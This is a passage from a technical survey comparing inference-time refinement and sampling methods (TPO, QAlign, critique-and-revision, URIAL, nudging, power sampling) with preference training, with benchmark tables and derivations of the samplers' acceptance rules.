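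| Best-of-60 | 60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO, 4 rounds of 3 | 20 | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| TMPC | 10 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

TPO improved the translations into English and Russian and made the German ones slightly worse. So TPO can work on the model it failed on in the original paper, at least with a reward model trained for the task. But it was unreliable, and in English and German it left about 6% of sentences without a proper counterpart in the other language.

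Best-of-60 did worse than a single ordinary answer in Russian and German. This looks like reward over-optimization, since choosing among 60 translations should lower quality only if the reward model often disagrees with the quality measure.

Further SFT did about as well as TMPC while making a tenth of the calls, probably in part because it learned from better translations. For each paragraph, its training data used whichever of three models' translations scored highest on an automatic metric. This was GPT-4o's about 91% of the time for Russian and German and 63% for English. The SFT model could imitate these translations directly, while the refinement methods used only a reward model trained to prefer them.

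A simpler method, with no search for good segments, also achieves at least about three-quarters of TMPC's improvement in each language. The same model translated a paragraph and then rewrote it one sentence at a time, scoring 92.7 in English, 90.4 in Russian and 91.0 in German.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested long answers on 1,024 HH-RLHF prompts whose preferred answers were especially long. GPT-4 preferred TMPC's answers to those from the DPO model and from best-of-20. GPT-4 was told to consider the level of detail, and its judgements were not corrected for length. Both could favour TMPC, which builds answers from accumulated material.

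TMPC also matched or beat TPO on average reward when each used 10 calls, and TPO needed about 20 to catch up. These counts seem to leave out the answers TPO writes before its first round, which would bring its totals to 13 and 23 by the formula given earlier. However, the 10-call version of TPO was faster, taking 90 seconds per answer compared with 108 for TMPC and 8 for an ordinary answer.

The last test, MBPP, has 500 short Python problems. TMPC keeps programs that pass at least one of a problem's tests and asks the model to improve them. It solved 61% of the problems with about 16 programs each, while TPO solved 48% after four rounds and best-of-35 also solved fewer than TMPC. The tests that guided the search were also used to judge the final program, so these scores are not comparable to ordinary benchmark scores, and a program could pass a problem's few tests and still be wrong. But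 best-of-N could use the same tests, so TMPC's lead suggests that revision found programs that 35 independent attempts missed. The comparison did not include an SFT or DPO model.

### Revision or more samples?

Revision uses extra compute, and extra compute helps by itself. *Self-Refine*, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without a reward model, makes seven model calls in three rounds. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that the fair comparison is a majority vote over seven independent attempts. With the same number of tokens, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a similar method called Reflexion both did worse than repeated sampling.

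Models often approve their own work too readily. In *ATLAS* (2026), the model giving feedback accepted the first draft on most questions, so Self-Refine usually stopped without changing anything. The content of the criticism may also matter less than it seems. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that parallel sampling beat sequential revision on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and that the request "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its solution.

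Other studies found the opposite. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), revision beat parallel sampling with a majority vote by 6.6 to 8.9 points on difficult science questions, at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for revision on competitive programming, about 0.49 against 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. That model had learned to generate and check solutions through reinforcement learning, so it was better prepared for revision than an ordinary model. Combining revision with parallel sampling worked best.

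Better feedback could explain some of the disagreement. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) had a supervisor model comment on each step of a solution. This beat a majority vote with matched compute by 5.0 points on science questions and 8.3 on programming, although the lead is somewhat inflated because it uses the best number of rounds for each benchmark. Commenting on each step also beat having the same supervisor comment on the final answer alone. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique to the revision loop helped in most settings, especially with weaker models, but the gains for one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model were only 2 to 3 points.

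Merging drafts is a compromise between the two approaches. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compared step-by-step revision with a method that writes drafts in parallel, condenses them and then refines the result. With 442,000 tokens each, revision scored 90.4 on AIME 2024 and merging scored 90.6, but merging had to generate only 172,000 of its tokens in sequence, so a user would wait less. The shorter wait is a practical reason to use methods like TSAN even where they don't improve accuracy.

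Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a single correct answer, but TPO is meant mainly for open-ended requests, where best-of-N is the natural method to compare it with.

### Trained critics

The most useful test on open-ended requests is in Nvidia's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked more than 7,000 people to write feedback on models' answers, and had others edit some of the answers in response. They used this data to train two 70-billion-parameter models, one to write feedback and one to make the edits. The editing model at first returned about 30% of answers unchanged, but a further round of reinforcement learning fixed this.

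The answers to be improved came from Nvidia's preference-tuned Nemotron model:

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, one answer | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron criticises and edits its own answer | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained feedback, Nemotron edits | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Trained feedback, trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| Trained editor, no feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |

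Every kind of editing helped on the easier requests in AlpacaEval, and editing without feedback helped most. On the harder requests in Arena-Hard, the model's criticism of its own work did not help, and only the trained pair made a noticeable difference. That gain of 2.0 points is borderline because each score has a margin of about ±1.5. Nemotron's own feedback was four to five times as long as the trained model's and often included requests for more detail, and its answers were 63% longer after editing.

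The trained pair did better with more compute. Using about 16 times the tokens of an ordinary answer, it scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard, while best-of-16 scored 88.5. This is the closest to an equal-budget comparison on open-ended requests, and it favours revision. People in a small test also favoured the refined answers over Nemotron's single answers. Of 44 usable prompts, they preferred the refined answer on 16 and the single answer on 7, and had no preference on 21. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

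Training a critic can help small models too. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model with a critic trained by reinforcement learning solved 75.9% of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.7% after two rounds of Self-Refine. The critic improved mainly at recognising whether an answer was right.

However, trained critics lack much of TPO's appeal because they need human feedback or reinforcement learning, and the developer has to train and run additional models. The refined answers can also be used to train the original model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron on refined answers to about 22,000 prompts, raising its single-answer Arena-Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4, practically the same as best-of-16.

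## Sampling against direct preference optimization on Tülu 3

None of the critique-and-revision experiments gave refinement and preference training the same starting model, preference pairs and number of samples per question. The closest to such a test is an experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models with QAlign, a sampling method that Faria and Smith presented at NeurIPS in 2025. It compares the DPO model, which Lambert and colleagues trained from the SFT model, with the SFT model guided by a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also built the reward model from that SFT model, according to the reward model's documentation, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM*. Each side gets 1,024 samples per question.

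### How QAlign works

Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, designed the underlying sampler for machine translation. QAlign uses it to sample from the RLHF target, p(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The procedure is as follows:

1. The language model writes a complete answer, and the reward model scores it.
2. The system picks a random position in the current answer, with all positions equally likely, and deletes everything from there on.
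3. The language model writes a new ending, and the reward model scores the new answer as a whole.
4. The system accepts the new answer with a probability A. If it rejects the new answer, it keeps the current one and counts it again.
5. After 1,024 samples, the system chooses the final answer by a vote.

The acceptance probability is

A = min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · L_old/L_new)

where r_old and r_new are the rewards of the current and new answers, and L_old and L_new are their lengths in tokens.

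This is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution with too many possible outcomes to sum over. The general rule multiplies two ratios. The first is the new answer's probability under the target divided by the old answer's. The second is the probability of proposing the old answer from the new one divided by the probability of proposing the new answer from the old one.

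The two answers share their opening, so its probability cancels from the target ratio, as does the sum Z(x) over all possible answers. That leaves

exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · p_ref(new ending) / p_ref(old ending)

To propose the new answer, the system must pick that cut point, which has a probability of 1/L_old, and the model must then write the new ending. To go back, it must pick the same point in the new answer, with a probability of 1/L_new, and the model must write the old ending. The ratio of the two is

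(L_old/L_new) · p_ref(old ending) / p_ref(new ending)

Multiplying the two ratios cancels the probabilities of the endings and leaves the rule above, so QAlign never needs the language model's probabilities. It could run on a commercial model through any API that lets users submit a partial answer for the model to continue.

Suppose the current answer has 200 tokens and a reward of 1.0, the new one has 250 tokens and a reward of 0.7, and β is 0.5, as in the Tülu 3 experiment. Then A = exp(−0.3/0.5) × 200/250 = 0.549 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the system accepts the worse answer 44% of the time. The length ratio corrects the procedure's bias towards long answers. At this β, an answer 50% longer than the current one needs about 0.2 points more reward to be certain of acceptance.

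The system accepts some worse answers so that it visits each answer in proportion to its target probability. In the earlier example, the target probabilities of answers A, B and C at β = 0.5 are 13%, 35% and 52%. If the answers are equally long and the system always rewrites from the start, then from C the model writes B 25% of the time, and the rule accepts this one-point drop in reward with probability exp(−2), about 13.5%. From B, the model writes C only 5% of the time, but the rule always accepts it. When the system spends 52% of its steps at C and 35% at B, moves in each direction between them make up about 1.75% of all steps, so the proportions no longer change.

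### How close 1,024 steps come to the target

The theory guarantees convergence only after enough steps, and long texts may need many. In a toy problem with a known target, Faria and colleagues' sampler matched the target better than reweighting independent samples did. But in their translation experiments, most of the accepted changes were near the end of the text, especially at low β. A cut near the beginning replaces almost all of the text, and the result is less likely to match the reward of an answer the sampler has already improved.

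This could matter for mathematics, where the opening lines often determine the approach. If a solution starts with a bad plan, the system may spend many steps rewriting the final calculations. Faria and colleagues suggest running several chains in parallel, which would make the openings more varied.

Faria and Smith chose β so that the system accepted about half of the proposals on 128 training problems from GSM8K, and kept this value for every benchmark. A high acceptance rate makes the system less likely to get stuck but doesn't guarantee that the samples have reached the target.

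It is also unclear how rejections were counted. In the paper's description of the steps, the current answer is counted again after each rejection, as the theory requires, but the paper also says that the method returns the accepted samples. High-reward answers are hard to displace, so they get much of their share of the vote from these repeats. If the vote left out the repeats, it followed the target less closely.

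### From samples to a final answer

For questions with a definite answer, QAlign returns the most common final answer among its samples, even if they reach it by different reasoning. In the example with A, B and C, a majority vote over the SFT model's answers would return A, while a vote over QAlign's samples would return C. The reward model can therefore replace the SFT model's most common answer with another, which may be better or worse.

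Longer texts rarely match exactly, so for these QAlign returns the most typical sample, which is the one with the highest average word overlap with the others, as measured by ROUGE-1.

Faria and Smith also tested a vote over independent samples, weighting each answer in proportion to exp(r/β). With unlimited samples, this would choose the same answer as QAlign. With a limited number, it can only reweight the answers the SFT model wrote, while QAlign builds on good answers it has already found.

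### Results on five benchmarks

All the scores are percentages, with 1,024 samples per question:

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| SFT, weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| SFT, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| SFT, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
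| DPO, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of general-knowledge questions. IFEval is the only benchmark here that needs the word-overlap method.

Of the four methods applied to the SFT model, QAlign scores highest on every benchmark. It beats the DPO model on MATH500 and TruthfulQA and scores slightly lower on the other three. Most of its 1.5-point lead in the average comes from TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, QAlign averages 70.9 and the DPO model 70.7. The 2.2-point lead on MATH500 is well within the margin of error of about ±4 to ±6 points for 500 questions.

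Voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single answer. Faria and Smith report that QAlign's average score is 57% higher than a single sample's, which implies that a single sample scores about 43. A plain majority vote raises this by nearly 20 points without preference data, and QAlign adds another 5. By comparison, the DPO model's majority vote scores 3 points higher than the SFT model's.

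The ranking of the two methods also depends on the number of samples. With few samples, the DPO model makes fewer errors than QAlign. The DPO model's majority vote stops improving sooner, but QAlign overtakes it only at large budgets.

The weighted vote is much worse than QAlign, but most of the difference comes from IFEval, where it scores 23 points below even the unweighted vote. One possible reason is that a few answers overrated by the reward model dominate the vote. At β = 0.5, an answer with a reward three points higher than another's gets about 400 times the weight. On the other four benchmarks, QAlign leads the weighted vote by an average of 3.3 points.

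### The lead on TruthfulQA

The 6.1-point lead on TruthfulQA is probably too large to be chance. If Faria and Smith used all 817 questions and the two methods' results are uncorrelated, the lead's margin of error is about ±4.8 points.

QAlign plausibly has a real advantage on TruthfulQA. A majority vote works when correct answers agree and mistakes are scattered. On questions about popular misconceptions, many mistakes also agree, so more votes may only confirm them. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark in the table where the SFT model does worse with a majority vote than with best-of-N, which suggests that the reward model provides useful information that the vote does not. Lambert and colleagues removed TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback, one of the main sources of preference data, so neither side had an obvious chance to memorise them.

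However, the DPO model does far better on TruthfulQA in Ai2's own tests:

| Test | SFT, one answer (Ai2) | DPO, one answer (Ai2) | DPO, majority vote (Faria and Smith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 45.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 76.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.9 |

Preference training raised the TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points in Ai2's tests, but by only 1.7 points when Faria and Smith compared majority votes. The different test formats may explain the gap. Ai2 showed the model six example questions and measured the probability it gave to the true answers. Faria and Smith gave no examples and, according to their published prompt, asked the model to reason and then choose a letter from A to D. If the full 9.3-point gain had carried over to their format, the DPO model's average across the five benchmarks would have been 67.1, the same as QAlign's.

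In Ai2's tests, a single answer from the DPO model scored 81.1 on IFEval, higher than either method reached with 1,024 samples. The scores are not directly comparable, because Faria and Smith sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which produces more varied and less reliable answers. But voting, which selects the most typical text, may also be a poor way to satisfy precise instructions, because an answer can share most of its words with the others and still have one paragraph too many. If so, voting gave the DPO model no benefit on this test and may have hurt it. More than a third of the DPO model's training pairs were about following precise instructions, so a better selection method might well have increased its lead on IFEval.

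### Why best-of-N did worst

Best-of-N did worse than a majority vote over the same samples, even though it used a reward model. Suppose that the SFT model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and that no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. A majority vote over 1,024 attempts will almost certainly be right. Best-of-N returns only the attempt that the reward model scores highest, and with so many candidates, that attempt is often one that the reward model overrates.

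In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar reward models score one correct answer above three wrong ones. They trained one of these models from the Tülu 3 SFT model, with the same preference data and learning rate as Ai2's reward model. On mathematics, it gave the correct solution the highest score 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When there are hundreds of wrong solutions instead of three, one of them is much more likely to score highest.

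The same kind of reward model works well for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with PPO, and also used them to choose the best of 16 answers from that model. These are some of the results:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average after PPO | Average with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the SFT model, Tülu 3 data | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
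| From the SFT model, Tülu 3 data, overtrained | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| From the SFT model, deliberately bad | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| From Llama Instruct, Tülu 3 data | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |

The two averages cover different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. On the tests used for PPO, the SFT model scores 54.1 with one answer and the DPO model scores 60.3. Among the reward models built from Tülu 3 models, the reasonably good ones whose training included Tülu 3 data brought PPO to about the DPO model's level. Two trained only on Skywork's data brought it to just 57.0 and 58.5, although they scored above 65 on RewardBench 2. The deliberately bad reward model in the table did not lower the average, but an even worse one cut it to 38.0. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably makes PPO more tolerant of the reward model's errors. Malik and colleagues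 also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides some of the damage a poor reward model could do.

Best-of-16 depended much more on the quality of the reward model. Across 113 reward models, its average score had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. But it could also make use of reward models built from Meta's Instruct model, which worked poorly for PPO. Refinement therefore has a practical advantage, since a developer can switch to a better reward model without checking that it suits the model being trained. QAlign might also have done better with a stronger reward model, but then it and DPO would not have used the same preference information.

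### A reward model made for mathematics

Faria and Smith ran a separate experiment with a reward model trained for mathematics, drawing up to 4,096 solutions per problem. It shows how QAlign behaves when the reward model is more or less reliable. It doesn't test whether refinement can replace preference training, because it started from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Instruct model.

On GSM8K, where the reward model was reliable, best-of-N had a lower error rate than QAlign for part of the range of budgets. Its error rate then began to rise, while QAlign's continued to fall. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant details, and QAlign needed a large budget there just to match a plain majority vote. Avoiding over-optimization therefore keeps extra samples from making results worse, but it can't supply information that the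 reward model lacks.

On Tülu 3, best-of-N began to get worse at a smaller budget than in the mathematics experiment. One would expect this from a reward model trained on general preferences.

### How equal the two sides were

Both methods start from the same model and use the same preference pairs, but they do not aim at exactly the same target. Lambert and colleagues used a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length in tokens to reduce the bias towards long answers. The term with Z(x), which cancels in ordinary DPO, no longer cancels when two answers differ in length. The DPO model therefore does not approximate the distribution that QAlign samples from, and the experiment compares the two methods only as practical recipes.

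For 1,024 samples, QAlign generates about half as many tokens as 1,024 independent answers would need, because it rewrites half of an answer on average. Faria and Smith conclude that it uses roughly half the compute, but they count only generation. The reward model also has 8 billion parameters, and reading a token takes about as much computation as generating one. If the reward model can reuse its calculations for the unchanged opening of each answer, scoring roughly doubles QAlign's total compute, which makes it about equal to that of generating 1,024 independent answers.

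With enough hardware, the DPO model can write all 1,024 answers at once, but QAlign takes much longer because it must finish each version before starting the next. If a full answer takes 10 seconds, one chain takes about 85 minutes, excluding scoring.

### Open-ended requests

Each question in four of the five benchmarks has a single correct answer, and a program checks the answers in the fifth, IFEval. None of the five measures whether people or a model judge would prefer QAlign's answers to the DPO model's. Preference training has its largest effect on this kind of comparison. In Ai2's tests, DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4% to 33.5%.

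QAlign's performance there is hard to predict, because ordinary writing has no majority answer and the text that shares the most words with the others may just be the blandest. A more natural test would compare the last sample from each chain with one answer from the DPO model. This would remove the benefit of voting, which accounts for most of QAlign's gain on the five benchmarks, and show how much the sampling achieves by itself.

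The results also come from one model family at one size. Malik and colleagues cite QAlign and used the same SFT model, but they did not rerun the method, and no other team seems to have published a replication.

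## Pretrained models with no instruction tuning

TPO and QAlign both started from models that had already learned to answer requests. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, so refinement would have to make it follow basic instructions as well as match human preferences.

### How far behind a pretrained model starts

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu et al., 2024) measured the gap for two older models with 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 2 and Ai2's OLMo. It used AlpacaEval's judge to compare each pretrained model with a version fine-tuned on 1,030 prompts with good answers. After controlling for answer length, the pretrained Llama 2 won 2.4% of the comparisons and the pretrained OLMo won 4.7%. The tuned versions had only this light fine-tuning and no preference training, so the gap to a preference-tuned model would probably be larger.

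Pretrained models already seem able to match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to a good answer to a different one. The pretrained Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. When they trained Llama 2 on the answers alone, without the prompts, its win rate against the instruction-tuned version rose to 43.3%. The main problem is therefore coverage, because the pretrained model usually ranks fitting answers above mismatched ones but gives other continuations much more probability.

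A few hand-written rules closed part of the gap without any training. The rules make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, penalise repetition and change the probabilities of 15 common tokens, such as "I" and "should". They raised Llama 2's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%.

All these win rates come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. They don't measure how often a good answer would appear among many random samples, which best-of-N depends on.

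Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. Other developers increasingly add such data, so some newer models described as "pretrained" may already have been trained on some of it.

### Examples in the prompt

Best-of-N only requires the model to generate answers, so it could run on a pretrained model if enough of the samples were usable. Critique and revision also requires the model to follow a new instruction for every critique, piece of advice and rewrite. A pretrained model might respond to the critique prompt with another answer or another user's question instead of a critique, and the mistake would then become part of the next prompt. TPO failed even on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Instruct model, so a pretrained model of that size would probably need help with these steps.

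The simplest approach is to give the pretrained model examples to imitate in its prompt. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, which puts a set of rules and three fixed example questions with answers before each request. The example answers open in a friendly way, work through numbered points and end with a summary, and the model follows the same pattern when it answers the request.

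Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10 over two turns of conversation. These are some of their results:

| Model | Pretrained with URIAL, turn 1 | Tuned, turn 1 | Pretrained with URIAL, turn 2 | Tuned, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
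| Llama 3, 70 billion | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the tuned version on the first turn for only two models, Llama 2 70B and an early Mistral 7B, and its developers had included both in their original tests. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model improved by 1.59 points on the first turn, while the pretrained one with URIAL improved by only 0.10, so the gap has grown as Meta's tuning has improved.

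The second-turn scores are low partly because URIAL's examples contain only one turn. Two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73.

Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. At temperature 0 with a repetition penalty, a pretrained Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version. A pretrained model sampled at temperature 1 is therefore an unnecessarily weak baseline.

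Adding good examples to the prompt helped until there were about 10 to 30 of them. Searching for especially helpful examples worked better. With six of these in the prompt, Llama 3.1 scored 7.81 on the first turn of MT-Bench, about half a point below the tuned model. This result is probably too favourable, because the examples were chosen by their effect on the MT-Bench score.

A pretrained model might be able to run TPO if its prompt included worked examples of critiques and rewrites. The prompt would be long, because each example would need a question, two answers, a critique, some advice and a rewrite. No one seems to have published a test of this idea.

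### Borrowing words from a small tuned model

A small tuned model can also guide a large pretrained one. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, proposed the following procedure:

1. The large model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, 30% or 40% in the main tests.
2. The small model writes the next word.
3. The large model continues from there until it is uncertain again.
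4. The answer ends when the small model, asked for its next word, finishes the answer within a few tokens.

The method works because a pretrained model tends to be uncertain at the points where tuning would change its choice. In an analysis of Llama 2, a threshold of 50% caught more than 80% of these points while flagging only 11% of all tokens. Small and large tuned models also tend to agree at these points. On open-ended requests, the top choice of the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was among the top three choices of the tuned 7-billion-parameter model about 70% of the time.

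In one example, a large pretrained Llama 2 model answers a word problem immediately and gets it wrong. When a small tuned model supplies the words "So, let's", the large model works through the steps and gets it right.

The table gives average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| Model family | Large pretrained | Small tuned | Large tuned | Large pretrained with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
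| Llama 2 (70 and 7 billion) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 (27 and 2 billion) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7 and 1 billion) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

Fei and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning, an earlier method that adjusts every token. It multiplies the large model's probability for each possible next token by the ratio of a small tuned model's probability to that of the same small model before tuning. On a smaller sample of questions, proxy-tuning averaged 53.2, 61.2 and 36.3 for the three families, while nudging averaged 58.0, 70.9 and 42.0. Proxy-tuning also took almost 19 times as long as nudging in their setup.

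These are the best results for bringing a pretrained model up to the level of a tuned one, but Fei and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best results for each model family. They also use "alignment" to mean following instructions, and all 11 tests have definite answers. Some of nudging's advantage comes from odd failures of the tuned models. For instance, the large tuned models tended to answer that a coin had a 50% chance of being tails when they were supposed to track whether several people had flipped it. GPT-4o rated nudging about level with the large tuned models on open-ended requests, but Fei and colleagues did not report a length-controlled win rate.

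Nudging also needs a small tuned model. It avoids tuning the large model, and it applies the preferences of the small model's developers.

With URIAL or nudging, a pretrained model could write reasonable answers for a reward model to choose from. No published study appears to have tested this on a preference benchmark such as AlpacaEval, with either best-of-N or critique and revision. Reward models learn mainly from pairs of reasonably well-formed answers, so they may score a pretrained model's rambling text unreliably. The best-studied method for pretrained models uses no reward model and has been tested mostly on reasoning.

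### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, started from evidence that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers mostly makes a model favour solutions it already considered likely. If so, one could get the same effect by sampling from a sharpened version of the pretrained model:

p_α(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^α

Here p(y|x) is the pretrained model's probability for a complete answer y to the prompt x. The exponent α controls the sharpening, and Karan and Du mostly set it to 4. Since p^α = p · exp((α − 1) · log p), the target of power sampling is the RLHF target with β = 1/(α − 1) and the model's own log-probability as the reward, whereas QAlign uses a reward model.

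Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts 40% of its solutions with method A and always finishes them the same way. It starts the other 60% with method B and then picks one of three endings with equal probability. With α at 4 and a temperature of 1/4, the results are:

| Solution | Original probability | Low temperature | Power sampling |
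|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| Method B, each of three endings | 20% | 28% | 5% |

At the first step, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it favours B. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power before adding them up. This weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it favours A, the most likely complete solution. Power sampling could help in mathematics, where a popular first step may lead to many different mistakes.

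Karan and Du sample from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, as QAlign does:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The system picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The system accepts the rewrite with the probability given below; otherwise it keeps the old text.
4. After 10 attempts, the model writes the next block. Later rewrites can still reach back into earlier blocks.

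The acceptance probability is

A = min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)])

where p is the pretrained model's probability for the whole text so far and q is the probability that the low-temperature sampler writes the rewritten part. Unlike QAlign, the procedure needs access to the model's token probabilities. It also returns a single answer without a vote. For an answer of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500, Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

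They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. The GRPO models trained on MATH problems. HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and GPQA contains difficult science questions:

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
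| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |

On MATH500, power sampling comes within 4 points of GRPO, a difference inside the margin of error. It scores higher on HumanEval, but with only 164 problems, those leads could also be due to chance. The study's most striking result, a 59.8-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval, comes from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. Microsoft had already instruction-tuned that model, so the result is not evidence about raw pretrained models.

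Of these benchmarks, AlpacaEval is the closest to a preference test. Power sampling beats GRPO on it, but the GRPO training used only mathematics. Power sampling's best score, 8.59, is below the 12.4 scored by the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, which had no preference training. The models differ, but there is no sign that power sampling makes up for missing preference training.

### Faster versions

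The Markov chain is slow because each rewrite must wait for the decision on the previous one. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) instead generates 64 candidate answers in parallel. Each has a weight that measures how well it fits the power distribution. Every 64 tokens, if a few candidates hold most of the weight, the system copies them and drops the others. At the end, it picks one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

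Power-SMC takes 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary generation, while the chain takes 10 to 43 times as long. Power-SMC reduces waiting time much more than computation, because the hardware still has to generate 64 candidates.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 71.5, the chain 70.6 and GRPO 74.0. Drawing 64 complete answers and returning the most probable one scored 67.0. Power-SMC also led GRPO by 22 points on HumanEval, but this is weak evidence for the sampler because the pretrained model already beat GRPO with ordinary sampling, 64.0 to 56.1, in Azizi and colleagues' tests. That 64.0 is almost twice what Karan and Du reported for the same model.

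Other teams have also reduced the computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the chain by generating trial continuations to estimate where each possible next token leads. In *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues keep the chain but rewrite only around tokens where the model was uncertain. On HumanEval, 56.7% of the blocks contained no such token, so the system could skip them. They report speeds up to 12.6 times the original chain's, with similar accuracy.

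*Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds an external reward to the sampling target. That would be a natural way to bring preferences into power sampling.

### Why a later test found smaller gains

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the original chain on three other pretrained models and compared it with their own GRPO-trained versions on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (AIME25):

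| Test and model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME25, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME25, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling but 9.6 to 10.9 points lower than reinforcement learning. The gap with reinforcement learning is too large and consistent to be chance. On AIME25, power sampling did no better than greedy decoding, which needs only one pass, though these scores are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems.

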